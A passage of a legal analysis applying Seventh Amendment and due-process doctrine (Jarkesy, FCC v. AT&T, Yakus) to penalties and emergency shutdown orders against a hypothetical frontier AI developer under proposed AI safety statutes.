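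- **The government wins because it may attach conditions to a privilege.** Congress might then try to license AI developers and let an agency fine those who break the license terms.
- **The farm wins because penalties belong in court.** Even Count 3 would then need a jury if the agency's penalty were binding.

### Applying the test to Larkfield

Under the law as of December 2026, the penalty satisfies step one for all three counts. The dispute would be over whether each count resembles a common-law claim closely enough to fall outside the public rights exception.

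| Count | Closest common-law claim | Main difference | Does Larkfield get a jury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: false statement about the test | Fraud | Nobody has to rely on the statement or lose money | Probably |
| 1: release without the promised test | Negligence or breach of contract | Nobody has to be hurt, and nobody bargained for the promise | Uncertain |
| 3: late incident report | Failure to warn, at most | The report goes to the government, not to people in danger | Probably not |

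**Count 2** looks a lot like *Jarkesy* because both concern reassurances about a check that never happened. Jarkesy allegedly told investors that an accounting firm would audit his funds, but no audit took place. Larkfield told the public that it had run a safety test when it had not.

The department would reply that the investors put money into Jarkesy's funds, while Larkfield's statement may not have led anyone to act. The RAISE Act's wording, which Congress has copied in this example, also doesn't use the word "fraud" or require the company to know its statement was false. These differences matter, but the common law allows suits over careless misstatements, and the Supreme Court did not require an exact match in *Jarkesy*. The jury claim would be stronger still under a statute like the FRONTIER Act, which requires knowledge.

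The department's best chance would be to present Count 2 as a filing offense. If Larkfield had made the false claim only in a confidential report to the government, the case would be about the accuracy of official records. But a court that looked at the substance might still treat the claim as a lie told to gain an advantage.

**Count 1** is the hardest to classify. Larkfield would argue that negligence law already requires a manufacturer to take reasonable care before selling a dangerous product, and that a duty to test is one example. It could cite the Fifth Circuit's comparison of data protection to negligence. Sotomayor argued that workplace safety rules were as closely related to negligence as securities law was to fraud. Larkfield could accept that comparison but conclude that both kinds of case need a jury.

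The department would answer that Count 1 has little to do with carelessness. Larkfield is liable if it promised a particular test and didn't run it, even if an expert would have thought the test unnecessary. In *Atlas Roofing*, the workers' families might have had negligence claims after the deaths, but the Supreme Court still let the agency enforce the safety rules.

The comparison with contract law seems weaker. A farm worker accepts a job order and works in return for what it promises. Nobody gave Larkfield anything in return for its framework, which the law required it to publish, and the government isn't a party to any agreement. The comparison would be stronger if Larkfield had written the framework into its contracts with customers, but even then the customers would normally be the ones to sue.

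On balance, the department has the better argument on Count 1, because the claim depends on a duty that only the statute creates. That argument would be less secure in the Fifth Circuit than in the Third.

Whether a developer can insist on a jury could depend on the wording of the statute. If Congress required "reasonable care" before release, the duty would resemble negligence. If it told the agency to list required tests by regulation, the rules would be more like the table of trench angles. A flexible standard is easier to adapt to new models, but it may therefore leave the agency unable to impose penalties itself.

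**Count 3** has no obvious common-law counterpart, since the common law never required companies to report accidents to a regulator within 72 hours. Larkfield could compare the duty to a manufacturer's duty to warn customers about a danger, but that duty protects people who might get hurt by letting them avoid it, while the incident report informs officials. The fixed deadline also resembles the rules in *Atlas Roofing*, because a judge only has to establish two dates and count the hours between them.

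Larkfield would have to rely mainly on the broader argument that any government suit for a penalty is an action in debt. A lower court would probably reject that argument while *Atlas Roofing* stands. The company should still raise the objection before the agency, because if the Supreme Court later changes the law, a court may refuse to consider an objection the company hadn't already raised.

### What happens if only some counts need a jury

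The department might have to take Count 2 to court while deciding Counts 1 and 3 itself. Both sides would pay for two proceedings about the same release, and the order of the cases could matter.

Suppose the department decided Count 1 first and found that Larkfield's test of an earlier version did not satisfy the framework. In the later trial on Count 2, the government might argue that the jury had to accept that finding. Courts often stop a party from disputing an issue it has already lost, and the Supreme Court held in *B&B Hardware v. Hargis Industries* (2015) that an agency's decision can have this effect. In *Parklane Hosiery Co. v. Shore* (1979), the Court let a judge's findings against a party bind that party in a later case that would otherwise have gone to a jury.

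Larkfield would reply that the earlier judge in *Parklane* sat in an Article III court, and that an agency must not indirectly decide what *Jarkesy* reserves for a jury. That is a good argument, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on it. Congress could avoid the problem by sending all related counts to the same court.

An order to run the missing test, unlike a penalty, would be equitable, so Larkfield could not demand a jury for it. An agency could probably issue such an order itself if the duty to test was a public right. But the Intuit ruling suggests that some courts would require an independent judge if the order concerned a false statement.

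### Would a license avoid the jury?

If the government won the farm case on the ground that it may attach conditions to privileges, Congress could try the same approach with AI. It might require a license to release a frontier model, make safety testing a condition of the license, and let an agency fine developers who broke the condition.

An AI license fits poorly in the public benefits category, which supporters of this approach would point to. That category lets agencies decide without a jury who receives benefits that the government creates, such as pensions and patents. AI developers released models before any licensing law existed, so a license would remove a prohibition that Congress itself had imposed. If removing a ban counted as creating a benefit, Congress could bring any business into this category by banning it and then licensing it.

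*Jarkesy* also points against the idea. The majority stressed that the SEC was regulating dealings between private parties in an existing market. The same is true of a developer selling access to its model. Because revoking a license is not a money penalty, an agency might validly do so over a skipped test without a jury, but still need a court to impose a fine.

### Export penalties and foreign commerce

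The public rights exception more plausibly covers the Commerce Department's existing penalties for illegal exports. In *Oceanic Steam Navigation Co. v. Stranahan* (1909), the Supreme Court let customs officials fine a steamship company for bringing in immigrants with dangerous contagious diseases. The company had no right to a trial first, because Congress's power over foreign commerce was so complete that nobody had a protected right to import anything. In *Jarkesy*, the Court emphasized that the 1909 ruling depended on this power and did not extend to business within the United States.

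The department can argue that exports, like imports, are foreign commerce. If Congress can stop a company from sending advanced chips or software abroad, it can require a license to send them and let officials fine those who export without one. Exporting without a license was also not a wrong at common law. A developer that sent controlled technology to a banned buyer would therefore probably be denied a jury.

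But the main precedents are about people and goods entering the country, and the history of export penalties helps the government less. Under the Embargo Act of 1807, which banned most exports, the government had to go to court to enforce many penalties, and New England juries often sided with the accused. A company could cite this as evidence that officials did not historically decide export penalty cases alone.

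The foreign-commerce argument also weakens the further a violation is from the border. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California as an export, even though nothing leaves the country. If the department fined a developer for lying on a license application, the claim would look much more like the fraud in *Jarkesy*. Under the Third Circuit's approach in the farm case, the department's power to decide some export violations would not automatically let it decide all of them.

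Congress could not avoid jury trials for Larkfield's three penalties merely by moving them into the export statute, because courts look at the substance of a claim. It would have a stronger case if it required developers to test a model for biological-weapons risks before sending its weights abroad. A fine for exporting the weights without that test would punish a breach of the conditions on foreign trade, but a fine for releasing the same untested model to American customers would not.

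## Penalty orders that bind only after a trial

Congress could let the Commerce Department issue penalty orders on all three of Larkfield's counts without a jury, as long as Larkfield did not have to pay until the government had won at trial. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement, route (c), by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T* on June 4, 2026. It avoids the *Jarkesy* question of which counts resemble common-law claims, because Larkfield could demand a jury on every count. But Larkfield could also ignore the order and wait for the government to sue, which might take years or never happen.

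### The location-data case

A cell phone regularly contacts the nearest cell site, so the phone company usually knows roughly where its customer is. Until 2019, AT&T and Verizon sold this location data, through intermediaries, to companies offering services such as roadside assistance. In 2018, news reports revealed security breaches. One of the companies, Securus, located phones for law enforcement officers, who were supposed to upload a warrant or similar authorization first. A Missouri sheriff reportedly got the data by uploading irrelevant documents.

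The FCC concluded that the carriers had not taken reasonable steps to keep the data confidential. It sent them notices in 2020, read their written responses and reduced Verizon's penalty. In 2024 it issued orders for about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon. Both companies paid under protest and asked appeals courts to set the orders aside, arguing that the FCC had punished them without a jury.

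The Fifth Circuit ruled for AT&T because the FCC had found the facts and set the punishment before any jury could be involved. The Second Circuit ruled against Verizon because the order did not by itself compel payment. The Supreme Court agreed with the Second Circuit. Chief Justice John Roberts, who had written *Jarkesy*, wrote that the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury before a company's legal obligations are finally settled, but not at any particular stage before that. The FCC's orders had not settled what the carriers owed.

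### What made the orders nonbinding

Roberts relied on four features of the FCC's procedure. Leaving an order unpaid adds no penalty or interest. The FCC cannot use the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings, and it cannot seize assets or place a lien on property. The government can collect only by winning a *de novo* trial on the facts and the law.

The carriers pointed out that the Communications Act sounds mandatory, since it lets the FCC "impose" a penalty and makes violators "liable" to the United States. The Court replied that "liable" here means only that the government may sue. A federal civil rights law similarly makes officials "liable" to people whose rights they violate, but nobody has to pay until a court rules. The order's only legal effect is to let the Department of Justice sue. Roberts compared it to the letter that some workers must get from a federal agency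 before suing for discrimination.

The SEC's penalties in *Jarkesy* failed this test. The SEC could collect them without suing, and if it did go to court, no jury could reconsider whether the defendant had broken the law.

### The older cases

The Court relied mainly on two precedents. One, *Meeker v. Lehigh Valley Railroad Co.* (1915), concerned a statute that let the Interstate Commerce Commission order railroads to compensate customers they had overcharged. If a railroad refused, the customer had to sue, and the commission's report served as prima facie evidence, which is enough to support a verdict if the other side doesn't rebut it. The Court upheld the statute because the railroad could still contest every issue before a jury.

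*Ex parte Peterson* (1920) concerned a dispute over coal deliveries. The trial judge had appointed an auditor to examine the facts and write a report that would serve as prima facie evidence. The Supreme Court allowed this because the jury would still make the final decision on the facts.

The FCC's procedure protects companies better than either arrangement, because its findings carry no weight at the trial. However, the commission in *Meeker* was helping to resolve a dispute between a railroad and its customer, and the auditor in *Peterson* worked for the court, so neither precedent involved a penalty that the government sought to collect for itself. This difference did not trouble any of the justices in *FCC v. AT&T*, but it could matter if Congress gave an agency's findings more weight.

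### Did the procedure coerce the carriers?

The carriers also argued that the FCC had forced them to give up their right to a jury, and that the Constitution does not let the government make a right too burdensome to use. If they had refused to pay, they would have had to wait for a lawsuit that might never come, with a public finding of wrongdoing against them and an unhappy regulator.

Roberts answered first that the right to a jury applies only to suits, so a company that is never sued has not lost it. He compared the carriers to a criminal defendant who complains that prosecutors dropped the charges before trial. The comparison is imperfect because dropped charges leave no official finding of guilt, while the FCC's order still declares the company liable.

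His second answer was that the harms of waiting were too small to count as coercion. An order can damage a company's reputation, but so can an indictment, and the Court has allowed criminal defendants to face the risk of a longer sentence if they insist on a trial. The FCC may consider the facts behind an unpaid order in a later proceeding, but the company can contest them again.

Companies still face considerable practical pressure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* argues that long agency proceedings, followed by an uncertain wait and an expensive trial, give the FCC leverage and often lead companies to settle.

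### Thomas's dissent and the open questions

Justice Clarence Thomas accepted the majority's interpretation for future cases but thought AT&T and Verizon deserved relief. In its 2024 orders, the FCC had told them to pay within 30 days and asserted that it could impose such penalties without a jury. Many courts had also refused to let companies dispute the FCC's legal conclusions in collection suits, and no carrier had ever received a jury trial in one. The government only later took the position that a company "may lawfully decline to pay", in the words of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Parties* (2026).

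Thomas's complaint about fairness is persuasive, because the carriers lost their chance of a trial by complying with the order. The majority did not reject the complaint on its merits, and left open whether the carriers could get a refund and in what proceeding.

The Court also left other questions open:

- **Must a company pay before it appeals?** Both sides assumed so, but the Court took no position.
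- **Does the Constitution require a fresh decision on the law as well as the facts?** The Communications Act already provides one, so the Court did not have to decide.
- **Do the FCC's penalties fall within the public rights exception?** The government did not ask the Court to consider this, according to the Citizens Utility Board of Illinois (2026), a public body representing utility customers, which filed a brief supporting the FCC.
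- **Could the FCC revive its unused formal hearing?** That procedure offers no jury trial before payment, so the agency would probably have to show that the public rights exception covered the case.

### Larkfield under the same procedure

An AI safety statute could copy the FCC's four features. The carriers' experience suggests that the statute should also require each order to state prominently that the company does not have to pay unless a court orders it to. At the Supreme Court argument, the government conceded that it cannot mislead someone into waiving a jury trial.

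Suppose Congress passes such a statute, and the Commerce Department issues a nonbinding penalty order against Larkfield for $6 million: $2 million for the skipped test, $3 million for the false statement and $1 million for the late incident report. Larkfield refuses to pay, and the Department of Justice sues.

The trial could turn out very differently from the agency's proceeding. On Count 3, the jury would hear the nurse and the Larkfield employee testify and could believe the employee, even though the under secretary had believed the nurse. Larkfield could also introduce evidence it had never shown the department, and the judge would decide independently what "critical safety incident" means.

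If the government won, the judge would probably set the amount, as in *Tull*. The statute should specify whether the judge could set a penalty above $6 million. If the judge could, Larkfield would risk a larger penalty by refusing to pay, but the Court has allowed longer sentences after criminal trials than after guilty pleas, which suggests that this risk would be constitutional.

### Changing one feature at a time

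The Supreme Court did not rank the four features or decide whether an order lacking one of them would still be nonbinding. A statute that departed from the FCC's model would therefore be less certain to be upheld, though some departures are much safer than others.

**The department's findings count as initial evidence.** This is the safest change, because *Meeker* and *Peterson* both allowed it. The jury would hear that the department had found Larkfield's earlier test inadequate, and could rely on that finding if Larkfield offered no evidence against it. Larkfield could object that the department, unlike the auditor in *Peterson*, was its accuser. A court would probably still uphold the statute if the jury remained free to reject the finding. It would probably strike down a statute that made the jury accept any finding supported by substantial evidence, because the department would then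 decide the facts instead of the jury.

**Interest accrues from the date of the order.** At 5 percent simple interest, the $6 million would grow by $300,000 a year, or $1.5 million over the five years the government has to sue. The government could argue that the order still created no duty to pay, because Larkfield would owe the interest only if it lost at trial. Larkfield would reply that interest compensates for late payment, and a payment can't be late before it is owed. A court could accept either argument, and Congress would gain little from taking the risk, because unpaid federal judgments already accrue interest from the date a court enters them.

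**Nonpayment blocks a license.** This change would probably fail because the order would have serious consequences before any trial if Larkfield could not release its next model until it paid. A developer earning $20 billion a year takes in $6 million in less than three hours, so it would almost certainly pay rather than wait for a jury. The Court's opinion suggests that the department could more safely consider the skipped test itself when deciding on the license, provided it let Larkfield contest the facts again and gave no weight to the unpaid order.

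### Energy penalties after the ruling

The Citizens Utility Board counts at least eleven other federal statutes that use a similar procedure, on subjects from nuclear safety to wildlife trafficking. The most prominent dispute is between the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, and American Efficient, a North Carolina company.

Grid operators pay some companies to reduce demand for electricity. American Efficient bought data from manufacturers and retailers on sales of products such as efficient light bulbs, then sold the expected energy savings to grid operators. FERC concluded that the company did not own or control those savings. In April 2026 it ordered the company to pay a $722 million penalty and, according to *Chairman Swett's Concurrence*, to give up about $410 million in unjust profits.

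The Federal Power Act had let American Efficient choose between a formal agency hearing and a prompt penalty order followed by a suit, and it chose the second. Under the Act, FERC "shall" sue if a company doesn't pay within 60 days, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion for Alleged Capacity Market* (2026). The FCC's procedure has no such requirement, so a company facing FERC is more assured of a trial.

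American Efficient had already asked a federal district court to stop the agency's proceeding. In November 2025 the court refused, because the company could have a jury trial before it had to pay anything. Steptoe's *District Court Rules That FERC Enforcement Proceedings Do Not Violate the Constitutional* reports that the judge also rejected the argument that years of agency proceedings would defeat the right to a jury. But the judge thought the right did apply, and compared violations of the market's rules to breach of contract. Larkfield could cite that comparison to argue for a jury on Count 1.

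The court later paused the case to await *FCC v. AT&T* and other rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service. No later decision in the case appears to have been published. Notice & Comment predicts that the government will almost certainly win, which seems reasonable because American Efficient had relied on the Fifth Circuit decision that the Supreme Court reversed.

*FCC v. AT&T* also weakens a challenge by Fabrice Polynice, a Florida radio operator who claims that a $2.39 million FCC order violated his right to a jury. Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* (2026) reports that he has broadcast without a license since at least 2012 and that the FCC has issued penalty orders against him since 2013. He did not dispute the facts of the latest violation, only his ability to pay.

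The ruling helps FERC less under the Natural Gas Act, which does not mention a *de novo* trial. FERC has interpreted this omission to mean that companies cannot have one. After *Jarkesy*, it suspended a case against the energy trader Total and promised not to penalize the company on the basis of a hearing before an administrative law judge. It later settled for a fraction of the penalty it first proposed. Steptoe suggests that FERC may need new legislation to fix the procedure. An AI statute should therefore expressly provide for a *de novo* trial.

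### Delay, refusal and the Justice Department

The FCC's case against the carriers shows how slow this route can be. The news reports appeared in 2018, and the FCC issued its orders in 2024. If the carriers had refused to pay, the Department of Justice could have waited until 2029 to sue. In a case that long, an AI company might replace the model at issue several times, and the engineers who tested it might leave. Congress could shorten the government's deadline for suing and require developers to keep their test logs until that deadline passes.

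The agency may also be unable to get its case to court. Under the Communications Act and many similar statutes, only the Department of Justice can sue, and it may decline because it has too few lawyers, doubts the evidence or has other priorities. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators expect only a small increase in the department's work. That seems likely for frontier AI because there are few developers. However, each case could require several lawyers and technical experts for years.

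Companies now have more reason to refuse payment, since they know the order doesn't bind them. Suppose the Department of Justice sued over half of all unpaid orders and won four-fifths of those suits. If courts awarded the full amount, a $6 million order would cost Larkfield an average of $2.4 million, plus its legal fees. These rates are invented, but any chance that the government won't sue reduces deterrence.

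Some companies will still pay to avoid an expensive public trial. Publicity about the order may also deter other companies, as OSHA's press releases did. For a large developer, bad publicity could matter more than $6 million.

A nonbinding order can also worry lenders and customers. American Efficient filed for bankruptcy in July 2026, three months after FERC's order. It listed liabilities of $1 billion to $10 billion (Russ, 2026, *NC Energy Efficiency Aggregator Hits Ch. 11 After $1B Penalty*). But the order may not have been the main cause. The grid operator PJM argued in the bankruptcy case that current regulations made the company's business impossible (Zigterman, 2026, *Grid Operator Objects To American Efficient's Ch. 11 Loan*).

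The agency stage has benefits too. The Citizens Utility Board argues that it forces officials to explain their case and consider the company's evidence before they sue. If Larkfield showed that its two model versions were nearly identical, the department might drop Count 1 and save both sides a trial.

### Two alternatives

Congress could instead let the company move its case to court at the start, or let the agency file its own lawsuits.

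| Design | When Larkfield can get a jury | Who sues or argues for the government in court | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinding penalty order | After the order, if Larkfield refuses to pay and the government sues | The Department of Justice | The suit may come late or never |
| Option to move the case | At the start, if Larkfield asks | The Department of Justice, unless the statute lets the agency do so | Developers may always leave in large cases |
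| Agency files its own suit | At the trial, if either side asks | The agency's lawyers | The agency needs a trial staff |

After receiving the charges, Larkfield would have, for example, 30 days to move the case to court. If it left the case with the Commerce Department, the department could hold a formal hearing and impose a binding penalty, because Larkfield would have waived its right to a jury. Larkfield might prefer the agency hearing for a technical dispute over Count 1, or to keep embarrassing test results out of a public trial. Some members of Congress proposed this option for agency cases after *Jarkesy*.

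The Congressional Research Service thinks *FCC v. AT&T* arguably supports the idea, since the Court saw no coercion in a choice between a jury and a different kind of review. But that support is indirect, because the FCC's order did not bind the carriers, whereas an agency's order would bind a company that had chosen to stay with the agency. A better precedent is *Wellness International Network v. Sharif* (2015), where the Court held that people can let a bankruptcy judge decide a claim that otherwise requires an Article III judge, if their consent is knowing and voluntary. The safest statute would therefore send the case to court unless Larkfield expressly chose the agency. If the statute treated silence as consent, a company that missed the deadline could claim it had never agreed.

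**The agency's own power to sue** is known as independent litigating authority. The SEC and FERC already have it. With this power, the Commerce Department could take Larkfield to court even if the Department of Justice had other priorities. But the trial would be no shorter or cheaper, and the new Under Secretary would have to hire experienced trial lawyers. The power would also give the agency little political independence, because the president could still remove the Under Secretary.

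Congress could combine these designs, as it did in the Federal Power Act, which gives the company a choice of procedure and lets FERC sue. For the few large AI developers, a nonbinding order alone would probably delay a trial that many of them would demand anyway. The order would be more useful if the statute also required the department to sue promptly and, as in *Meeker*, let the jury treat the department's findings as initial evidence. The government could then use the department's technical work at trial, and Larkfield would not have to wait five years to learn whether there would be a trial.

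## Emergency orders and the penalty for disobeying them

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order Larkfield to switch off a model immediately, and a court could fine the company up to $10 million for each day it disobeyed. The fine follows route (a), because the U.S. attorney general would have to sue for it. But the order binds Larkfield as soon as the company receives it, unlike the FCC's penalty orders. The bill also bars the court in the penalty case from re-examining whether a final order was valid, so a jury deciding whether Larkfield left the model running could not also decide whether the model was dangerous.

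This would probably be constitutional for a final order, which Larkfield could have challenged in court first. It is much harder to defend for a provisional order, because some provisional orders might never receive ordinary court review.

### How an order starts and ends

Suppose the bill is law, and government testers report that Larkfield's model can guide a novice through a step in making a pathogen, one that no public source explains. The Secretary may issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first give Larkfield notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.

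The order could bar some users, require a particular filter, or stop all use of the model, including by Larkfield's own staff. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Larkfield receives the provisional order, which takes effect |
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing |
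| 40 | Decision due, if Larkfield made its request on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

If Larkfield requests a hearing, the Secretary can't issue a final order before deciding the request. If the Secretary took too long, the provisional order would therefore lapse on day 45, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. Requesting a hearing early also helps the company, because a request on day 1 forces a decision by day 31, and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision.

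A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding. The U.S. House of Representatives text does not provide for a new hearing before a renewal, but Larkfield could challenge each renewal in court. It could also ask the Secretary to lift the order and get an answer within 14 days.

### What counts as "adequate evidence"

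At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan omits it.

The standard most likely comes from federal contracting. The government may suspend a contractor on adequate evidence, which its purchasing rules define as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, which would also hear appeals under section 8, compared this standard to probable cause for an arrest, which requires more than an uncorroborated accusation but less than proof at trial. Larkfield could argue for a preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, but Congress would have chosen different words.

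A higher standard of proof might not help much, because the Secretary has to prove only a risk. Evidence of a 30 percent chance that the model can supply the missing step would not prove by a preponderance that it can, but might easily prove the "foreseeable and material risk" that the bill's definition requires. The standard would matter more for past events, such as whether a thief copied the model's weights.

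The word "imminent" may not narrow the power much either. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a present risk of a distant disaster, such as a model that might contribute to an attack in five years. Larkfield would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court would decide the point for itself. The federal surface-mining statute is clearer because it defines an imminent danger to the public as one that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone can correct it.

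If the Secretary has published methods for judging these risks, a final order must include an assessment that applies them. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, and a Secretary who published none would have more freedom. In discussing the White House's secret framework for reviewing new models, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that published thresholds and fixed timelines separate a governance process from mere official discretion. By that test, section 8 has the timelines but lacks the thresholds.

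### The Secretary's hearing officer and the wait for a court

The Secretary may choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision on their own order. Because the bill does not require a hearing "on the record", Larkfield would get only an informal hearing, and the hearing officer could be someone who helped prepare the order. Under *Withrow*, combining these roles does not by itself violate due process. Congress could still require an officer who had not worked on the case, which would add little delay.

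Larkfield would get one unusually strong right, access to "all information on which the Secretary relied". The bill makes no exception for classified material, so this right is broader than the one the court recognized in *Ralls*. The department would probably still demand a security clearance, and the bill has no procedure for a company whose lawyers lack one.

Until a final order is issued, courts may hear only constitutional challenges to section 8 or to the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act. A claim that the Secretary misjudged the evidence could have to wait 44 days. The government's shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 19 days, so a provisional order of similar length could end before any judge reviewed the evidence.

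A company can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days of the suit. The order stays in force unless the court pauses it. The court applies the arbitrary-and-capricious test, so it would accept a reasonable technical judgment about the model.

Judges do not always defer in a crisis. *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration* (LeClercq, 2023) describes how the Supreme Court blocked the Biden administration's workplace vaccine and masking rules in January 2022 because the majority thought the agency had exceeded its statutory power. A developer would likewise do better to argue that the danger was not "imminent" than to dispute the test results.

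### Acting before a hearing

Due process usually requires a hearing before the government takes property, but emergencies are an old exception. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize and destroy poultry it considered rotten without holding a hearing first. The owner could sue afterward and try to prove that the food had been fit to eat.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to Larkfield's case. The Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. The operator could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days and then go to court, whereas Larkfield might wait 40 days for the Secretary's decision.

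The Supreme Court has reached different results on how long a suspended person can be made to wait for a hearing and decision. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but that it violated due process by not guaranteeing a prompt one afterward, since he might have served the whole suspension before getting a decision. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court unanimously accepted a possible 90-day wait for a suspended bank president. A grand jury had already indicted him, so an independent body had found probable cause.

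No independent body would have examined the case against Larkfield, but the danger to the public could be far greater than in either case. A court would probably accept the 40 days if the Secretary had solid evidence of a biological threat. It might require a faster hearing if the evidence was thin and the order took a company's main product offline.

### What the jury could decide

Since *Tull* gives defendants a right to a jury in government suits for civil penalties, Larkfield could demand one to decide whether it had obeyed the order. For example, if the order let hospitals keep using the model with a biology filter switched on, the jury might have to decide whether the filter had failed for three hours. If Larkfield replaced the model with a smaller one, the jury might have to decide whether the company had trained it "in substantial part" on the banned model's outputs. The judge would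 probably set the amount of the penalty.

The fine alone might not make a large developer obey. If half of a company's $20 billion annual revenue came from the banned model, the model would bring in about $27 million a day, well above the maximum daily fine for one violation. The other sanctions are stronger. Once the attorney general showed a violation, the court would have to order compliance, and anyone who willfully violated the emergency order could face up to ten years in prison.

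Suppose Larkfield kept the model running for five days after a final order, and later tests showed that the model could never have supplied the missing step. The company could still owe $50 million. It could not avoid liability by showing that nobody had been in danger, but because the bill sets no minimum fine, it could ask the judge for a small one on that ground.

Larkfield would argue that this violates the Seventh Amendment. The supposed danger is the reason for the fine, and under *Granfinanciera*, Congress cannot avoid a jury by relabeling a claim. Unlike the companies in *FCC v. AT&T*, Larkfield could not contest the agency's central finding at trial.

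The government would reply that the violation is disobeying the order, whether or not the Secretary was right about the danger. Historically, courts of equity needed no jury to order someone to stop a dangerous activity. The Supreme Court held in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) that a person who disobeys a court's injunction usually cannot escape punishment for criminal contempt by showing that the injunction was wrong.

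The government has the better Seventh Amendment argument, but the comparison with contempt is imperfect because an independent judge issues an injunction. A court reviewing the Secretary's final order would ask only whether the decision was reasonable, so nobody outside the Commerce Department would decide for themselves whether the risk existed. This is a more serious problem under due process than under the Seventh Amendment.

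### *Yakus* and the ban on reopening an order

The main precedent for deciding an order's validity separately from whether someone violated it is *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Albert Yakus, a Massachusetts meat dealer, was tried for selling beef above a wartime price limit. The statute let sellers protest a limit to the price administrator and then appeal to a special court, but Yakus had not protested, and the statute barred every other court from considering whether the limit was valid.

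The Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6–3. It held that Congress could have one tribunal decide whether a regulation was valid and another decide whether someone had broken it, as long as the first gave an adequate opportunity for review. The Court also rejected his claim that a jury should decide whether the regulation was valid, because Congress had defined the crime as willfully disobeying it. Justice Wiley Rutledge objected in dissent that Congress cannot direct a court to convict people of breaking a regulation while forbidding it to consider whether the regulation is lawful.

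*Yakus* strongly supports the ban on re-examining final orders, since Larkfield could take a final order to the court in Washington. But the Supreme Court decided the case during World War II, and Justice Lewis Powell later suggested it might not apply in peacetime. The price limits in *Yakus* also applied to a whole market, whereas an emergency order depends on facts about one company's model, and trials normally resolve disputes of that kind. On the other hand, Larkfield could hardly overlook an order addressed to it, while a small butcher might overlook a price regulation.

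*McLaughlin*, the 2025 fax-advertising case, does not remove the ban, because the Supreme Court treated separately those laws in which Congress expressly forbids such challenges, as section 8 does. The fax law contained no express ban, so the Court did not decide when such a ban violates due process.

Even an express ban on challenges leaves some room for a defense. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), a demolition company faced criminal charges for breaking an asbestos rule. The Clean Air Act barred defendants from challenging an "emission standard" at trial, but the Supreme Court let the company argue that the rule was not one. Larkfield could similarly argue that the Secretary's document was not a valid final order under section 8 because the provisional order had already lapsed.

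The bill doesn't settle what happens if Larkfield disobeys a final order while challenging it in court, and then wins. The government could still demand penalties for the days before the court set the order aside. *Yakus* left a similar question open, but Congress changed the price-control law about three months later. A defendant with a good-faith objection could then ask to pause the enforcement case and take the objection to the special court. If that court held the regulation invalid, the enforcement case ended. Adding a similar clause to section 8 would delay the fine without letting Larkfield turn the model back on.

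### A provisional order without court review

Suppose Larkfield ignores a provisional order for 40 days, and the Secretary then lets the order lapse without issuing a final one. The attorney general could sue for up to $400 million. The ban on re-examination covers only final orders, but another clause denies courts jurisdiction to review a provisional order until a final one is issued. Because no final order was issued, Larkfield might have to pay without a judge ever having examined the Secretary's evidence.

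*Yakus* would not justify that result, because the decision depended on the availability of review elsewhere. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use a deportation order to convict people of illegal re-entry if they had been denied any court review of it. That was a criminal case, so it applies most directly to section 8's prison terms. But in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Whitman* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit also objected to heavy civil penalties. It held that the Clean Air Act violated due process by letting the EPA issue orders based on "any information available" and then seek penalties for disobeying them without proving the original violation.

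The D.C. Circuit upheld EPA orders to clean up toxic waste in *General Electric Co. v. Jackson* (2010), even though a company could not challenge them immediately. The court relied on the company's right to refuse to comply, wait for the agency to sue and contest the order then. A court could uphold section 8 by reading the jurisdiction clause to block only suits that try to stop provisional orders, which would leave companies the same defense. Congress would do better to write that defense into the bill.

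An emergency order also binds anyone who knows about it and helps the developer break it, such as a cloud company that hosts the model. Only the developer can request a hearing, so other companies could have an even stronger objection.

### The case for speed and the case against

A stolen or misused model could do serious damage before a court finished hearing evidence. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' statements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Alliance for a Better Future praises the bill's "meaningful emergency response authority." Some groups think the bill would let the government intervene too late. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* credits the bill with providing a way to halt deployment, but objects that developers would still decide whether to release a risky model. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes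 independent checks on AI, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. For example, the government could sue Larkfield over its skipped test but could not use section 8 until it had evidence of imminent risk.

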